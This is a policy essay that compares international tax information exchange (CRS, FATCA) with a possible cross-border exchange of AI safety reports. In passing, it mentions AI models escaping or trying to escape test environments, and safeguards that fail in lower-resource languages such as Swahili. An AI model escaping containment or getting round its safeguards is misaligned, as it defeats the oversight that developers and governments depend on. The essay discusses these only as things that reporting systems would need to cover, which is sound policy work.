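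In autumn 2026, the Danish tax authority decrypts the file and uses the tax number to match the record to the engineer. At an invented rate of five kroner to the Singapore dollar, the interest comes to 30,000 kroner. Nothing more needs to happen if she has declared it. Otherwise, the authority can ask her to explain, and if her answer is unconvincing, it can use the account number in the record to request the account statements from Singapore.

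Officials intervene only at the end, once there is something to investigate. But the Danish tax authority does not learn of interest paid in March 2025 until about eighteen months later. Tax authorities can tolerate this delay because they can still correct an old assessment.

Singapore and Denmark exchange information under a bilateral agreement, which they signed on 13 March 2017 and which came into force on 5 June that year. Singapore began making such agreements in 2016 and signed the multilateral one only on 21 June 2017. Its tax authority, IRAS, still lists ten countries with which it uses bilateral agreements, including Britain and Norway. Governments can evidently start with a few willing partners and join a wider agreement later without replacing their existing ones.

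### How many countries take part

In 2025, the OECD counted 127 jurisdictions that had begun exchanging information under the CRS or had committed to a starting date. About 100 of them made their commitments in 2014, and most of those that joined later are developing countries without a financial centre. According to the OECD's monitoring report, 97% of jurisdictions had delivered on their commitment to start.

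Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain each sent data to 90 partners in 2025, the highest number. Denmark sent data to 89, up from 66 in 2018, and Singapore to 86, up from 50. Newcomers start with fewer partners, and Armenia sent data to 21 in its first year. The figures include cases where the laws were in place but the banks found no accounts to report, so they measure the number of working relationships, not the amount of data.

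Some countries have not kept their commitments to exchange data. Trinidad and Tobago was due to start in 2018 and still had not, while Jordan and Montenegro had missed their 2023 start date. Curaçao had paused its exchanges to review its confidentiality arrangements. The United States is outside the CRS and exchanges bank data under its own law, FATCA, on terms that are not fully reciprocal.

The system has been much slower to change than to expand. In August 2022 the OECD adopted amendments to cover electronic money, among other things. Some required banks to report new details, such as whether an account is joint and whether the holder has provided a valid self-certification. To exchange these details, authorities must sign the OECD's *Addendum to the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement*. A country that is not ready can ask its partners to accept data under the old rules for a transitional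 period.

The first exchanges under the new rules are due in 2027, five years after the OECD adopted them, but countries that need longer can have up to three more years. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 planned to start in 2027 and 40 planned to use the extra time. Singapore expects to start in 2028. This delay is tolerable for bank accounts because they change slowly, but a definition of a large training run or a dangerous capability could be out of date before the first exchange.

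### What an AI version would need

AI authorities would find the residence rule the hardest part of tax exchange to reproduce. If a Californian company's model, running in an Irish data centre, recommended the wrong drug doses in a Japanese hospital, California, the EU and Japan would all have good reason to want the report. So would any other country whose hospitals use the model. No single country would be the natural recipient, the way Denmark is for information about the engineer's savings.

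Governments could send such a report to every member, or only to countries where the model is available, but either choice would give sensitive information to many more recipients than a bank record has. They would have to decide who receives reports before automating any exchange. The table compares the layers of the tax system with what exists for AI.

| Layer | In the tax system | What an AI version would need | State in December 2026 |
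|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Article 6 of the convention | A legal basis for sending information about companies abroad routinely | Missing, except within the EU |
| Reporting law | National laws that oblige banks to report | Laws in every sending country that oblige developers to report | The EU, California and Korea have versions; New York's duties start in January 2027; Britain is still deciding |
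| Common standard | The CRS | Shared definitions of a serious incident, the conditions of a test and the size of a training run | Missing; governments have adopted none for exchange |
| Rule on destination | Country of tax residence | A rule on which countries receive each record | Missing |
| Competent authority agreement | Mutual listing, deadlines, suspension and notice | The same clauses, with a named office in each country | Missing |
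| File format | A common XML format | Agreed fields and codes, with room for technical explanation | Missing; governments have adopted none for exchange |
| Transmission system | The Common Transmission System | An encrypted channel open to all participants | Five Eyes channels, which most members of the institutes' network cannot use |
| Monitoring | The Global Forum | A body that checks whether members send what they promised | Missing |

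Some of the missing layers would be fairly easy to supply. The ten members of the institutes' network form only 45 pairs, so they could begin with a short agreement and a simple form. They could probably have an encrypted channel built within a year or two, as the OECD did for many more users.

The common standard is likely to take longer, partly because some AI laws have come before it. In tax, the OECD wrote the standard first, and legislators in places such as Saint Lucia could copy it into their law. In AI, the EU, California, New York and Korea have already passed laws with their own definitions and thresholds. An agreement among them could cover only the information that all their laws already require, or it could depend on legislators reopening laws they have only just passed. Starting with the overlap would be quicker, but it might leave out some of the information that foreign authorities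 most want.

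## How good is the exchanged tax data, and has it reduced evasion?

Automatic exchange has made ordinary foreign bank accounts much harder to hide. In Denmark it appears to have closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, which is the tax residents owe on wealth abroad but don't pay. It works less well for money that people hold through companies. This difference depends largely on who reports the data and whether anyone checks it.

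### Matching records to taxpayers

A tax office cannot do much with a foreign bank record until it has matched the record to a known taxpayer. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, asked 34 governments for figures and obtained data on 16 countries. Overall matching rates were available for four of these: 82% in Germany, 95% in Belgium, and 96% in both Norway and Spain.

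Individuals hold about 97% of the reported accounts, so these rates mostly describe people who bank in their own names. Accounts in the names of companies and other entities matched far less often, at 72% in Belgium and 39% in Germany. Denmark and Britain supplied a different measure for passive entities, which are companies that mainly hold investments. The Danish authority had information on the real owners for 60% of these accounts, and the British authority for 59%.

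Entities hold 3% of accounts on average, but 48% of the reported wealth. In Denmark, their share of the wealth is 82%. Passive entities hold 63% of the money that financial centres report to Denmark, compared with 17% of the money that other countries report.

Matching works for people because their records include a tax number, a date of birth and an address. Companies have no internationally valid number, and a foreign bank often does not know a company's home-country registration number. If a passive company has four owners, the tax office has to identify each of them separately.

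### What auditors found in five EU countries

The most detailed outside check on how governments handle the data is the European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021). The auditors visited Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain and examined the years 2014 to 2019, when the system was new.

Across the EU, only 70% of the individuals' bank accounts that member states reported to each other came with a tax number, although banks were legally required to record it. In the five countries visited, matching rates for bank data ranged from 70% to 95%, and the highest rates tended to involve a lot of manual work. None of the five followed up on the records it had failed to match.

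The five countries did little to check their banks' reporting. Only one tested the quality of banks' data before sending it abroad. Four kept no register of the institutions that had to report, so they had no easy way to notice a missing return. All five had penalties in law, but none had ever imposed one.

The auditors also drew samples of incoming information and traced what happened to each item. They sampled four kinds.

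| Kind of information | Items sampled | Matched to a taxpayer | Evidence of use for tax purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 75 | 55 | 32 |
| Other income, such as salaries and rents | 75 | 51 | 13 |
| Advance tax rulings and pricing arrangements | 50 | 36 | 2 |
| Large companies' country-by-country reports | 50 | 20 | 2 |

Tax offices used 43% of the bank records and 4% of the rulings. A ruling describes how a government intends to treat a company's affairs. Someone has to read it and work out why it matters, whereas a computer can check a bank record against a tax return. The auditors heard that the summaries of rulings were sometimes too thin to understand, which also made it hard for officials to justify requesting the full text. An AI evaluation result would probably be more like a ruling than a bank record.

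Member states had to give each other yearly feedback, but in practice they reported only their matching rates. They didn't explain why some records had failed to match, so senders learnt little from their mistakes.

### The Global Forum's ratings

The Global Forum later gave an "on track" rating to all five countries that the auditors criticised. The two bodies may have applied different standards, or the countries may have improved before the Forum's reviews, most of which date from 2022.

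The Forum's first reviews of how the exchange works in practice covered 108 jurisdictions. According to the OECD, reviewers judged 68 of them on track, meaning the government had a complete system for checking its banks and was using it. Another 19 were partially compliant, with credible plans that they still had to carry out, and the remaining 21 were non-compliant.

Jurisdictions have evidently found it easier to pass the laws and send the data than to check that the data is correct. Most of the non-compliant jurisdictions were sending their files every year. The Bahamas, Kuwait and Vanuatu, for example, had the right laws and were rated well for transmission, but failed on collecting the data from their banks. In a separate review of legislation, 114 of 118 jurisdictions had laws that were fully or substantially in place.

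Governments have checked financial institutions much more since 2022. They told the reviewers that they had examined the procedures of more than 35,000 institutions and imposed over 4,400 penalties. These checks uncovered about 1.9 million wrongly reported or unreported accounts in 2022 and 1.8 million in 2023. That is a little over 1% of all reported accounts, but governments examined only some institutions, so the true error rate is unknown.

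The data has improved too. Three-quarters of jurisdictions have become better at collecting tax numbers, and nearly every record now includes a date of birth. Banks reported about 1.03 million "undocumented" accounts in 2020 and about 311,000 in the latest figures. These are accounts with no indication of where the holder lives for tax purposes. Part of the fall comes from relabelling, because many banks had misunderstood the category.

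These figures come mostly from governments themselves. In a second round of reviews, assessors have been visiting 99 jurisdictions and meeting their tax officials, financial supervisors and banks. The Forum planned to publish the results in 2026, and they should be a better guide than the first ratings.

### Has evasion fallen?

Exchange on request brought little money home. Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy* studied the treaties that havens signed before the CRS. It found that a treaty between, for example, France and Switzerland reduced French residents' Swiss deposits by about 11%, and that most of this money moved to other havens.

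Deposits in tax havens fell by between 12% and 35% after the CRS took effect, according to the studies that Boas and colleagues reviewed. But deposits can also fall because people move money into something the CRS does not cover. To measure evasion, researchers need to compare what banks report with what taxpayers declare.

The Danish tax authority gave researchers access to its data. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, linked all 300,000 reports on foreign accounts that Denmark had received to the tax and bank-transfer records of about 5 million adults. They then looked for three ways people might have started paying tax on their foreign wealth.

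From 2013, when the G20 adopted automatic exchange as its new standard, transfers to Denmark from Danes' own accounts in havens rose sharply compared with other transfers from the same havens. For each krone that came back, the wealth reported on the owner's tax return rose by about a krone, so the money had almost certainly been undeclared.

Others left the money abroad and began to declare it. The number of people who reported foreign financial income roughly tripled when the exchange began. The timing suggests that the exchange caused this, because countries joined in different years and each group of account holders reacted in the first year that Denmark received data on them. People also responded when the tax authority wrote to tell them it had received a report. But most of the new declarations came from people with little foreign income, so the extra tax was modest.

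For the third, the authority audited 500 people. The researchers drew them at random from everyone whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more in interest and dividends than the person had declared, so they could estimate how much tax such audits would recover from the whole group. *Tax Enforcement in a Globalized Economy* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2022) gave preliminary results from 318 finished audits. About 60% had led to a correction. Errors in the exchanged data explained about a quarter of those that had not, or roughly one finished audit in ten.

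Boas, Johannesen, Kreiner and two co-authors combined the three effects and estimated that the exchange had closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, with money brought home contributing the most. This is strong evidence because it rests on real tax records and several separate research designs. But the audit part of the estimate measures what the authority could detect, so some of the 70% seems to be tax that Denmark would collect only if it audited widely.

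### Would other countries get the same result?

Probably not every country has benefited as much as Denmark. The Danish researchers warn that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) summarises work by the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, and notes that the amount of wealth held offshore worldwide has not fallen since the CRS began. If money had come home everywhere on the Danish scale, that total would probably show some sign of it.

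Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, used records from Switzerland's tax amnesty to compare groups of Swiss taxpayers before and after the exchange began, and also found substantial effects on compliance. In Britain, HMRC estimated that 4% of the people whose foreign accounts it had matched under-declared their foreign income in the 2018–19 tax year, which cost about £0.3 billion.

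A high matching rate does not ensure that a tax authority makes full use of the data. Norway can match 96% of its records, but its tax authority made limited use of them before 2022 because they arrived too late and often did not make clear who owned the account or what kind of investment it held. The authority has since concentrated on wealthy taxpayers and reports better results.

Revenue totals are weaker evidence. Governments credit international tax cooperation with identifying €135 billion since 2009, according to RegFollower. But that total starts eight years before the first CRS exchange, so it cannot show how much the CRS added.

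### How much is still missing?

The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) reports that in 2024 tax authorities exchanged information on over 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion in assets, and presents this as further proof that cooperation has ended bank secrecy for tax purposes. The total cannot prove this because it includes the savings accounts of people who once studied or worked abroad and the accounts of ordinary trading companies, and it can count a joint account once for each holder.

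Boas, Collin and colleagues tried a fairer comparison for five countries. They compared only what financial centres had reported about individuals, including those who control passive companies, with the Observatory's estimate of how much households in each country hold offshore. That estimate starts from a gap in international statistics. Countries together report more securities held by foreigners than foreign securities owned by their residents, and researchers attribute most of the difference to wealth in havens.

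The reports covered 63% of the estimated wealth for Denmark and Spain, 44% for Slovenia and 88% for Britain, and exceeded the estimate for Germany. The researchers put the average at about 70%, on an optimistic reading. But Britain, Germany and Spain had not removed double-counting, which accounted for 41% of the Danish total before correction. If double-counting made up the same share in those three countries, the average would fall to 54%.

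In a later paper with data from more countries, *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, Boas, Collin and colleagues found coverage between 38% and 93%. Overall, Parrinello estimates that havens report about 40% less than people hold there. This figure is rough because it depends directly on the estimate of offshore wealth, which may contain errors. The comparison also leaves out accounts in the United States, which reports under its own system. Still, there is a shortfall in four of the five countries before any correction and in all five after it.

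Weak enforcement in some havens is one likely cause. Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage that compared havens by how seriously they enforced the CRS. Account holders seem to have worked out which havens enforced it. The amount of money returning home rose by up to 73% where enforcement was strong, but the study found no response where it was weak, even though those havens had formally adopted the same standard.

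### Ways round the system

Some people moved their wealth into assets that banks do not report. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Governments have since drawn up an agreement on exchanging property data, but only 26 countries had committed to it by January 2026.

*Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) found that households cut their deposits in havens that had agreed to exchange data and moved some of the money to havens that had not.

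A third method is to buy citizenship, which some countries sell for as little as $100,000. The new passport can help a customer persuade a bank that they live in the country that issued it. The bank's record then goes to that country instead of the customer's home country. After countries began selling citizenship, deposits in tax havens registered to residents of those countries rose by about 50%, according to research by Langenmayr and Zyska that Parrinello summarises.

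Company owners can also describe the company as an active business, because banks do not have to report the owners of active companies. Banks start from what the customer tells them, and a bank that wants to keep the customer and avoid extra work has little reason to question it.

In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man, covering 37,000 accounts and about 4,500 customers between 2007 and mid-2019. They found that the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there, because the duty fell on the funds, trust companies and wealth managers that held the accounts for their clients.

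This was legal because the CRS lets an investment company count as a financial institution if an outside manager runs part of its portfolio. The company then reports on its own owners, so its bank no longer has to. Some of these firms belong to the clients they report on. Bomare and Collin also found that the customers most at risk of being reported had closed their accounts in advance.

The Global Forum rated the Isle of Man "on track" on every count. That rating may well be fair, since the reviewers assess whether a government applies the standard, and the standard let the bank pass its reporting duty to another party. Foreign tax authorities could not have found the problem either, because the file they receive contains only what the reporting institution chose to include. Parrinello recommends making banks report every account they hold, since a bank has a reputation to protect and already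 collects most of the information for money-laundering checks.

### Who would report on AI developers?

*How Countries Should Share Tax Information* (Cockfield 2017) observed that, before these exchanges began, governments generally knew only what taxpayers disclosed about their activities abroad. The CRS also gave governments reports from banks, an arrangement tax specialists call third-party reporting. It works because a bank gains little by hiding one customer's interest and may be fined for doing so. Danish taxpayers who began declaring their accounts knew that the tax office would have another figure to compare with theirs. Even so, the Danish researchers note that cross-border reports leave much more room for evasion than reports from banks and employers at home.

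AI laws mostly rely on self-reporting. Developers write the incident reports when their own models break out of test environments, report the test results of models they hope to sell, and count the FLOP in their own training runs. In tax terms, developers are closer to the Isle of Man investment firms than to the bank.

The comparison is a little unfair to the developers. A frontier developer is a large, well-known company with a reputation to protect, like a big bank, and it has thousands of employees who might notice a false report. Matching should also be easier because only a handful of companies train frontier models, although authorities would need a common way to identify each model version. But a developer has far more to lose from an honest report than a bank has from reporting a customer.

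Automatic exchange would not fix this, because it would send the developer's account to more governments without giving any of them a second source to check it against. For each kind of AI information, governments therefore need to know who else has the same facts and could be made to report them. Hospitals and banks that use a model may see its failures, which is an assumption behind Singapore's proposed pilot. Government institutes can run their own tests, and a cloud company that rents out chips may notice a very large training run. Where there is no third party, the sending authority would have to inspect the developer's records itself, as the better tax authorities now do with their banks.

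## Which countries would send, which would receive, and why would senders agree?

A government needs a reason to send its reports on AI models abroad. In tax information exchange, the reason is mostly reciprocity, the rule that a country receives information only if it can send the equivalent. Denmark tells Singapore about Singapore residents' accounts in Denmark, and Singapore does the same for Danish residents. This works fairly well because nearly every country has both banks and taxpayers with money abroad. Most countries have no frontier AI developers, so under the same rule they would have little to send in return.

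### How reciprocity works in tax

Before a country can receive CRS data, it must be able to collect and send data that meets the standard. It needs a reporting law, a computer system and confidentiality arrangements that satisfy the Global Forum's reviewers. It does not need a large banking sector, since a report that banks found no relevant accounts still counts as an exchange in the OECD's figures. Nauru and Niue have committed to the standard although neither has any institutions that would have to report. Partners can send each other very different amounts of data because the rule concerns their ability to send it, not the quantity.

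Under the OECD's agreement on crypto-assets, a country that wants to send information without receiving it can list itself as non-reciprocal, meaning it "will send, but not receive", and the secretariat publishes the list. This status suits places with no income tax. The Cayman Islands, for instance, sent bank data to 84 partners in 2025, but its officials would have little use for figures on the interest their residents earn abroad.

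There is no opposite status for a country that wants to receive data but cannot yet send it. This shuts out tax administrations that lack the money, staff or technology to collect bank data and transmit it securely. Only nine of Africa's 54 countries appear in the OECD's table of jurisdictions due to have started exchanging data by 2025, and one of them, Senegal, had not yet sent any. Ethiopia is not in the table. If an Ethiopian resident hides money in Zurich, the Swiss tax authority will not send Ethiopia the record under the CRS, though Ethiopia probably needs the revenue more than Denmark does.

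Parrinello recommends relaxing the requirement for these countries, but also gives the argument for it, that reciprocity gives countries a stake in joining. A country that could receive everything and send nothing would have less reason to make its banks report, and other countries' tax evaders could move their money there. Letting poorer countries receive information for a few years before they have to send any might be a reasonable compromise.

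### How the United States made others send

The United States is the world's largest financial centre and has stayed outside the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). It collects data on its own taxpayers' foreign accounts under the 2010 Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA).

FATCA requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report them to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% of the payment. The penalty applies to the bank's income from American investments in general, so it can far exceed what the bank earns from its American customers.

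Privacy or bank secrecy laws barred many banks from giving customers' details to a foreign government, so their governments negotiated agreements with the United States. Under the most common type, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to Washington, and the United States does not apply the penalty. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed to this approach in 2012. By 2022, FATCA agreements covered 113 countries, according to Parrinello.

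The agreements also pushed European countries towards exchanging data with each other. A 2011 EU directive required any member state that cooperated more widely with a non-EU country to offer the same cooperation to any other member that wanted it. In 2013 the same five governments announced a pilot exchange among themselves, modelled on FATCA. The OECD published the CRS the following year.

The United States did not offer the same in return. Even under its reciprocal agreements, it mainly sends interest on individuals' deposits and income from American investments. It does not send account balances or name the owners behind a company. According to the OECD, the United States acknowledges in these agreements that it needs to reach "equivalent levels" of exchange, and makes a political commitment to pursue the necessary regulations and support legislation. The OECD still described this as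 a commitment in 2025, ten years after the first FATCA exchanges.

The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg argues in *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020) that market power explains both outcomes. Foreign banks needed access to American finance, so their governments gave up bank secrecy, and no other government had enough leverage to make the United States do the same. This seems right about how automatic exchange began, but it is less convincing about why so many countries have joined since.

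Seventeen of the jurisdictions in the OECD's table are developing countries that volunteered, including Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan. They had few foreign deposits to protect and expected to learn about their own residents' money abroad. Pressure probably mattered more for the financial centres, which stood to lose customers. Some of that pressure came from the Global Forum, which can identify a jurisdiction as relevant and set a date for it to start. It did this to Morocco in 2025, setting a deadline of 2028.

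In AI, the United States and China would be in the position the financial centres were in. They have authority over the companies that other countries want to know about, and they would learn less from an exchange than their partners would. Most financial centres were too small to resist pressure from Washington, but no government can put similar pressure on Washington or Beijing.

### Most pairs of countries would have nothing to exchange

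Suppose that only two of the ten members of the institutes' network had frontier developers, and that each member could report only on its own developers. In one of the 45 pairs of members, both sides would have something to send. In 16 pairs, only one side would, and in the other 28, neither would.

A country without frontier developers could still satisfy the letter of the tax rule. Kenya, for instance, could require developers by law to report serious incidents, receive no reports because no developer there is large enough, and tell its partners each year that it had nothing to send. Tax partners accept this because the country might have something to send the next year, and because a law that covers every bank stops the country from becoming a new place to hide money. An American official would have less reason to accept it from Kenya for AI incidents, since a frontier developer is unlikely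 to move there to avoid reporting.

More countries could send information if they could also report on foreign developers that sell to them. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American developer whose model causes a serious incident may therefore have to report it to the AI Office, so the EU could hold reports on American models without asking the US government for them. The Act uses access to EU consumers to make foreign developers report, much as Congress used access to the American financial market to make foreign banks report under FATCA.

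The method has limits. A developer can delay a model's release in Europe or leave out some features, and it would lose much less by leaving a country of five million people than by leaving the EU. Smaller countries could adopt the same reporting rules together, so that a company would have to leave all of them or none. The reports would also mainly cover models already on the market, and a foreign authority might most want to hear about unreleased ones.

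### Which country should receive a report?

Tax authorities send account information to the country where the account holder is resident. AI has no equivalent rule, which affects countries' willingness to share as well as where reports would go. Singapore's tax authority gives up almost nothing by sending Denmark a Danish resident's bank balance, because it has no use for the information. A report on a dangerous model would be useful to US officials, so they would give up more by sharing it.

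Several criteria could replace residence. Reports could go to the country where the harm occurred. This rule is simple and hard to object to, but if a developer catches a model trying to escape a test environment, nobody has been harmed, so no country would receive the warning. Reports could instead go to every country where the developer offers the model. Leading developers sell over the internet to most of the world, so this would mean sending reports to nearly every country. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer does not know which countries have users.

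A rule based on dependence might work better. Each country would register the models that its hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries rely on, and then receive reports about them. The registration would determine who receives a report, as a customer's declaration of residence does at a bank. It would also give sending governments a reason to choose one recipient over another. But a list of the models a country's power grid depends on would be very useful to an attacker, and many governments could not compile one today.

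None of these rules would work for training-run notifications, because a model in training has no users and has harmed nobody. Members would instead have to agree on who belongs to the group.

### What could receivers offer in return?

If most countries have no developers to report on, they need something else to trade. Testing skill is probably the most valuable thing they could offer, but few have it. Britain has the strongest claim to it. Bloomberg has described its AI Security Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Developers have let the institute test models before release because its findings are useful to them. The US government has its own testers in CAISI, but a second team may find flaws they missed.

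Many more countries could send reports from people and businesses about failures in the AI they use, which is the idea behind Singapore's proposed pilot. These reports become more useful when countries combine them. If a medical model gives a dangerous answer once in every million uses, a small country might see two cases in a year and assume they were chance. Ten such countries would have about 20 cases between them, enough for someone to look for a pattern. The developer might want this information as much as its government does.

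Countries could also test models in their own languages. Developers do much of their safety training in English, and safeguards that hold in English may fail in a language with less training data. A Kenyan team is better placed than a Californian one to check whether a model will explain how to make a weapon when asked in Swahili. Such a failure matters to the United States too, because an attacker anywhere can translate a question.

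Governments could also offer market access, which is a cruder incentive. When deciding which models their ministries and hospitals may buy, they could favour those whose home governments share safety information. FATCA suggests that this can work, but only if the market is too important for companies to lose. Favouring these models could also provoke retaliation, especially from a US administration that wants to promote AI exports.

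Together, these incentives might persuade a sender to share some incident reports. They are less likely to persuade it to share detailed results on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, since a sender that considers those results secret would not trade them for hospital reports.

### Tiers of membership

Some proposals allow for unequal contributions and give members different rights. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three tiers for the institutes' network in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the network first met.

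| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Work in every activity, and help with running the network |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | Working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | Work in the groups, and relevant information |
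| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Particular projects and selected resources | Expert advice |

They also proposed a small secretariat. The members with the most developed institutes, which they expected to be Britain and the United States, would have permanent seats, and other core members would rotate. Countries with small budgets could be represented by a regional institute instead of each paying to build its own.

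Unlike the tax rule, the scheme would let an associate receive something before it could send much. Adan and colleagues argue that sharing some test results would help institutes stay informed even if only a few of them had access to the models. The scheme is also more realistic about trust, because they expect core members to have strong cybersecurity and suggest that testing methods for national security risks might stay among governments that already share intelligence.

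The tiers rank countries by how much they can contribute, which has little to do with how much they need to know. A country with only two officials working on AI, but whose hospitals all use one American model, might need an urgent warning about that model more than a core member would. It might be better to base access on the type of information, for example by sending incident warnings to every member and detailed cyber results only to a few. A country could then receive warnings without having to build an institute.

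China is another difficulty. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting individual Chinese experts, university centres or research organisations as associates or observers, because the United States and its allies may not want the Chinese government to join. That could help with scientific discussion, but it would do little for automatic exchange, because a university centre, unlike the Cyberspace Administration of China, cannot demand information from Chinese developers.

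### Why senders might refuse

Companies and their home governments have a commercial reason to withhold information. According to Adan and colleagues, an institute might not want to share details of a model's architecture, or techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities in tests, because another country's companies could use them to build stronger systems. Developers might also agree to fewer voluntary tests if they knew the results would go abroad, so automatic exchange could leave authorities with less information to share.

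National security gives governments a stronger reason to withhold information. Tax data rarely helps an enemy, but an enemy who read that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system would know which model to use and what to attack. Governments might share such a report with one ally and refuse another, whereas under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) for tax data they are expected to accept every interested partner that meets the standard.

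In 2026 both the United States and China went further and began to treat advanced AI as something whose export the state controls.

#### The American order of June 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government sees the models before any other trusted partner does, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

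On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed US approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off, according to the University of Surrey. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. A Biden administration rule had briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list, but Trump rescinded it on returning to office.

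About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

The order concerned the use of models rather than the sending of reports about them, but it still matters for exchange. A foreign institute's staff are foreign nationals, so an order this broad would stop them from testing the model themselves and leave them dependent on American results. The Commerce Department also gave its instructions in a type of letter that the government does not publish, according to the law and policy site Just Security, so a partner government might not know which models it could no longer ask about.

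Test records may also be subject to export controls. Another article on Just Security explains that today's frontier models can probably generate technical information that American arms-export rules already cover, such as code for guiding a missile. Testers check for this ability by trying to get the model to produce such information. If it does, the full test record contains controlled information, and emailing it to the authority in Tokyo could be an export. Sending only the score would avoid the problem, but the foreign authority would learn less.

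American policy has remained hard to predict. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan quotes a senior official telling Politico why, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report.

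Two days before that report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the government enforces this, the United States will have federal incident reports to exchange and will no longer depend entirely on reports from states such as California. American policy is therefore moving towards both collecting more information and controlling more tightly who else gets it.

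The legal position is unclear even to specialists. The preview framework is unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, lists as unresolved whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because developers have seen what export controls can do to them. A foreign authority will struggle to negotiate an exchange with the United States until it knows which models and results the framework restricts.

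But the United States may have a commercial reason to share safety information. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The Surrey paper recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments, since commercial contracts gave customers no protection in June. Safety information could be part of such a deal. If the US government wants Japanese hospitals to buy American models, it might agree to tell Japan when those models fail.

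#### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry set a 15 November deadline for public consultation, with final rules to follow. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

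The strictest category would ban some exports. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the category would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

On its face, the Chinese draft would interfere less with ordinary use than the American order did, since a foreign customer could still use a Chinese model over the internet. But it could limit what authorities tell each other. A short notice that a Chinese model had caused an accident would probably contain no restricted technology, but a detailed explanation of why an agent in a Chinese power company failed might well contain some. The cases on the banned list are also among those a foreign security agency would most want to understand.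 The commerce ministry says one purpose of the controls is to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. It could use that argument to justify either sending a warning or withholding the details.

Export controls need not prevent exchange, because the government that imposes them can also grant exceptions. Governments already share weapons designs with allies under licence. An AI agreement would need something similar, perhaps a standing permission for named authorities to receive agreed types of report. Lutnick's list of trusted partners shows that the United States can grant access this way at short notice. But the US government alone decided who was on that list, and it can remove receivers from such a list as quickly as it adds them.

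### What happened to Russia's tax data

The OECD's table shows that Russia sent bank data to 69 partners in 2021, but it lists "No data" for each year from 2022 to 2025. The OECD gives no reason, but the gap begins in the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, many of its partners stopped sending it tax information. Britain announced its suspension in March 2022, and Switzerland suspended all exchange of tax information with Russia in September, including bank account data. According to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax-related information with Russia* (2022), all EU member states, the United States and Canada had taken similar steps.

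That explains why Russia stopped receiving data from these countries, but not why the table has no figure for what Russia sent. Russia may have stopped sending to some partners in response, or it may still send data for which the OECD has no publishable figures. The second is a real possibility because Russia's tax service still keeps a list of countries for automatic exchange. According to RegFollower, the version in force since 22 December 2025 names 71 states and nine territories, including the newly added Kenya, Thailand and Uganda. Being listed does not prove that a country exchanges data with Russia, since the list also includes Trinidad and Tobago, which had never started exchanging. "No data" therefore leaves open whether Russia's exchanges ended.

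Switzerland left under an exception in the tax convention that lets a government refuse to act against its own public policy. It did not use the account-data agreement's clauses on notice and suspension. The same article of the convention lets a government withhold trade secrets. In an AI agreement, that exception could cover much of what an evaluation contains.

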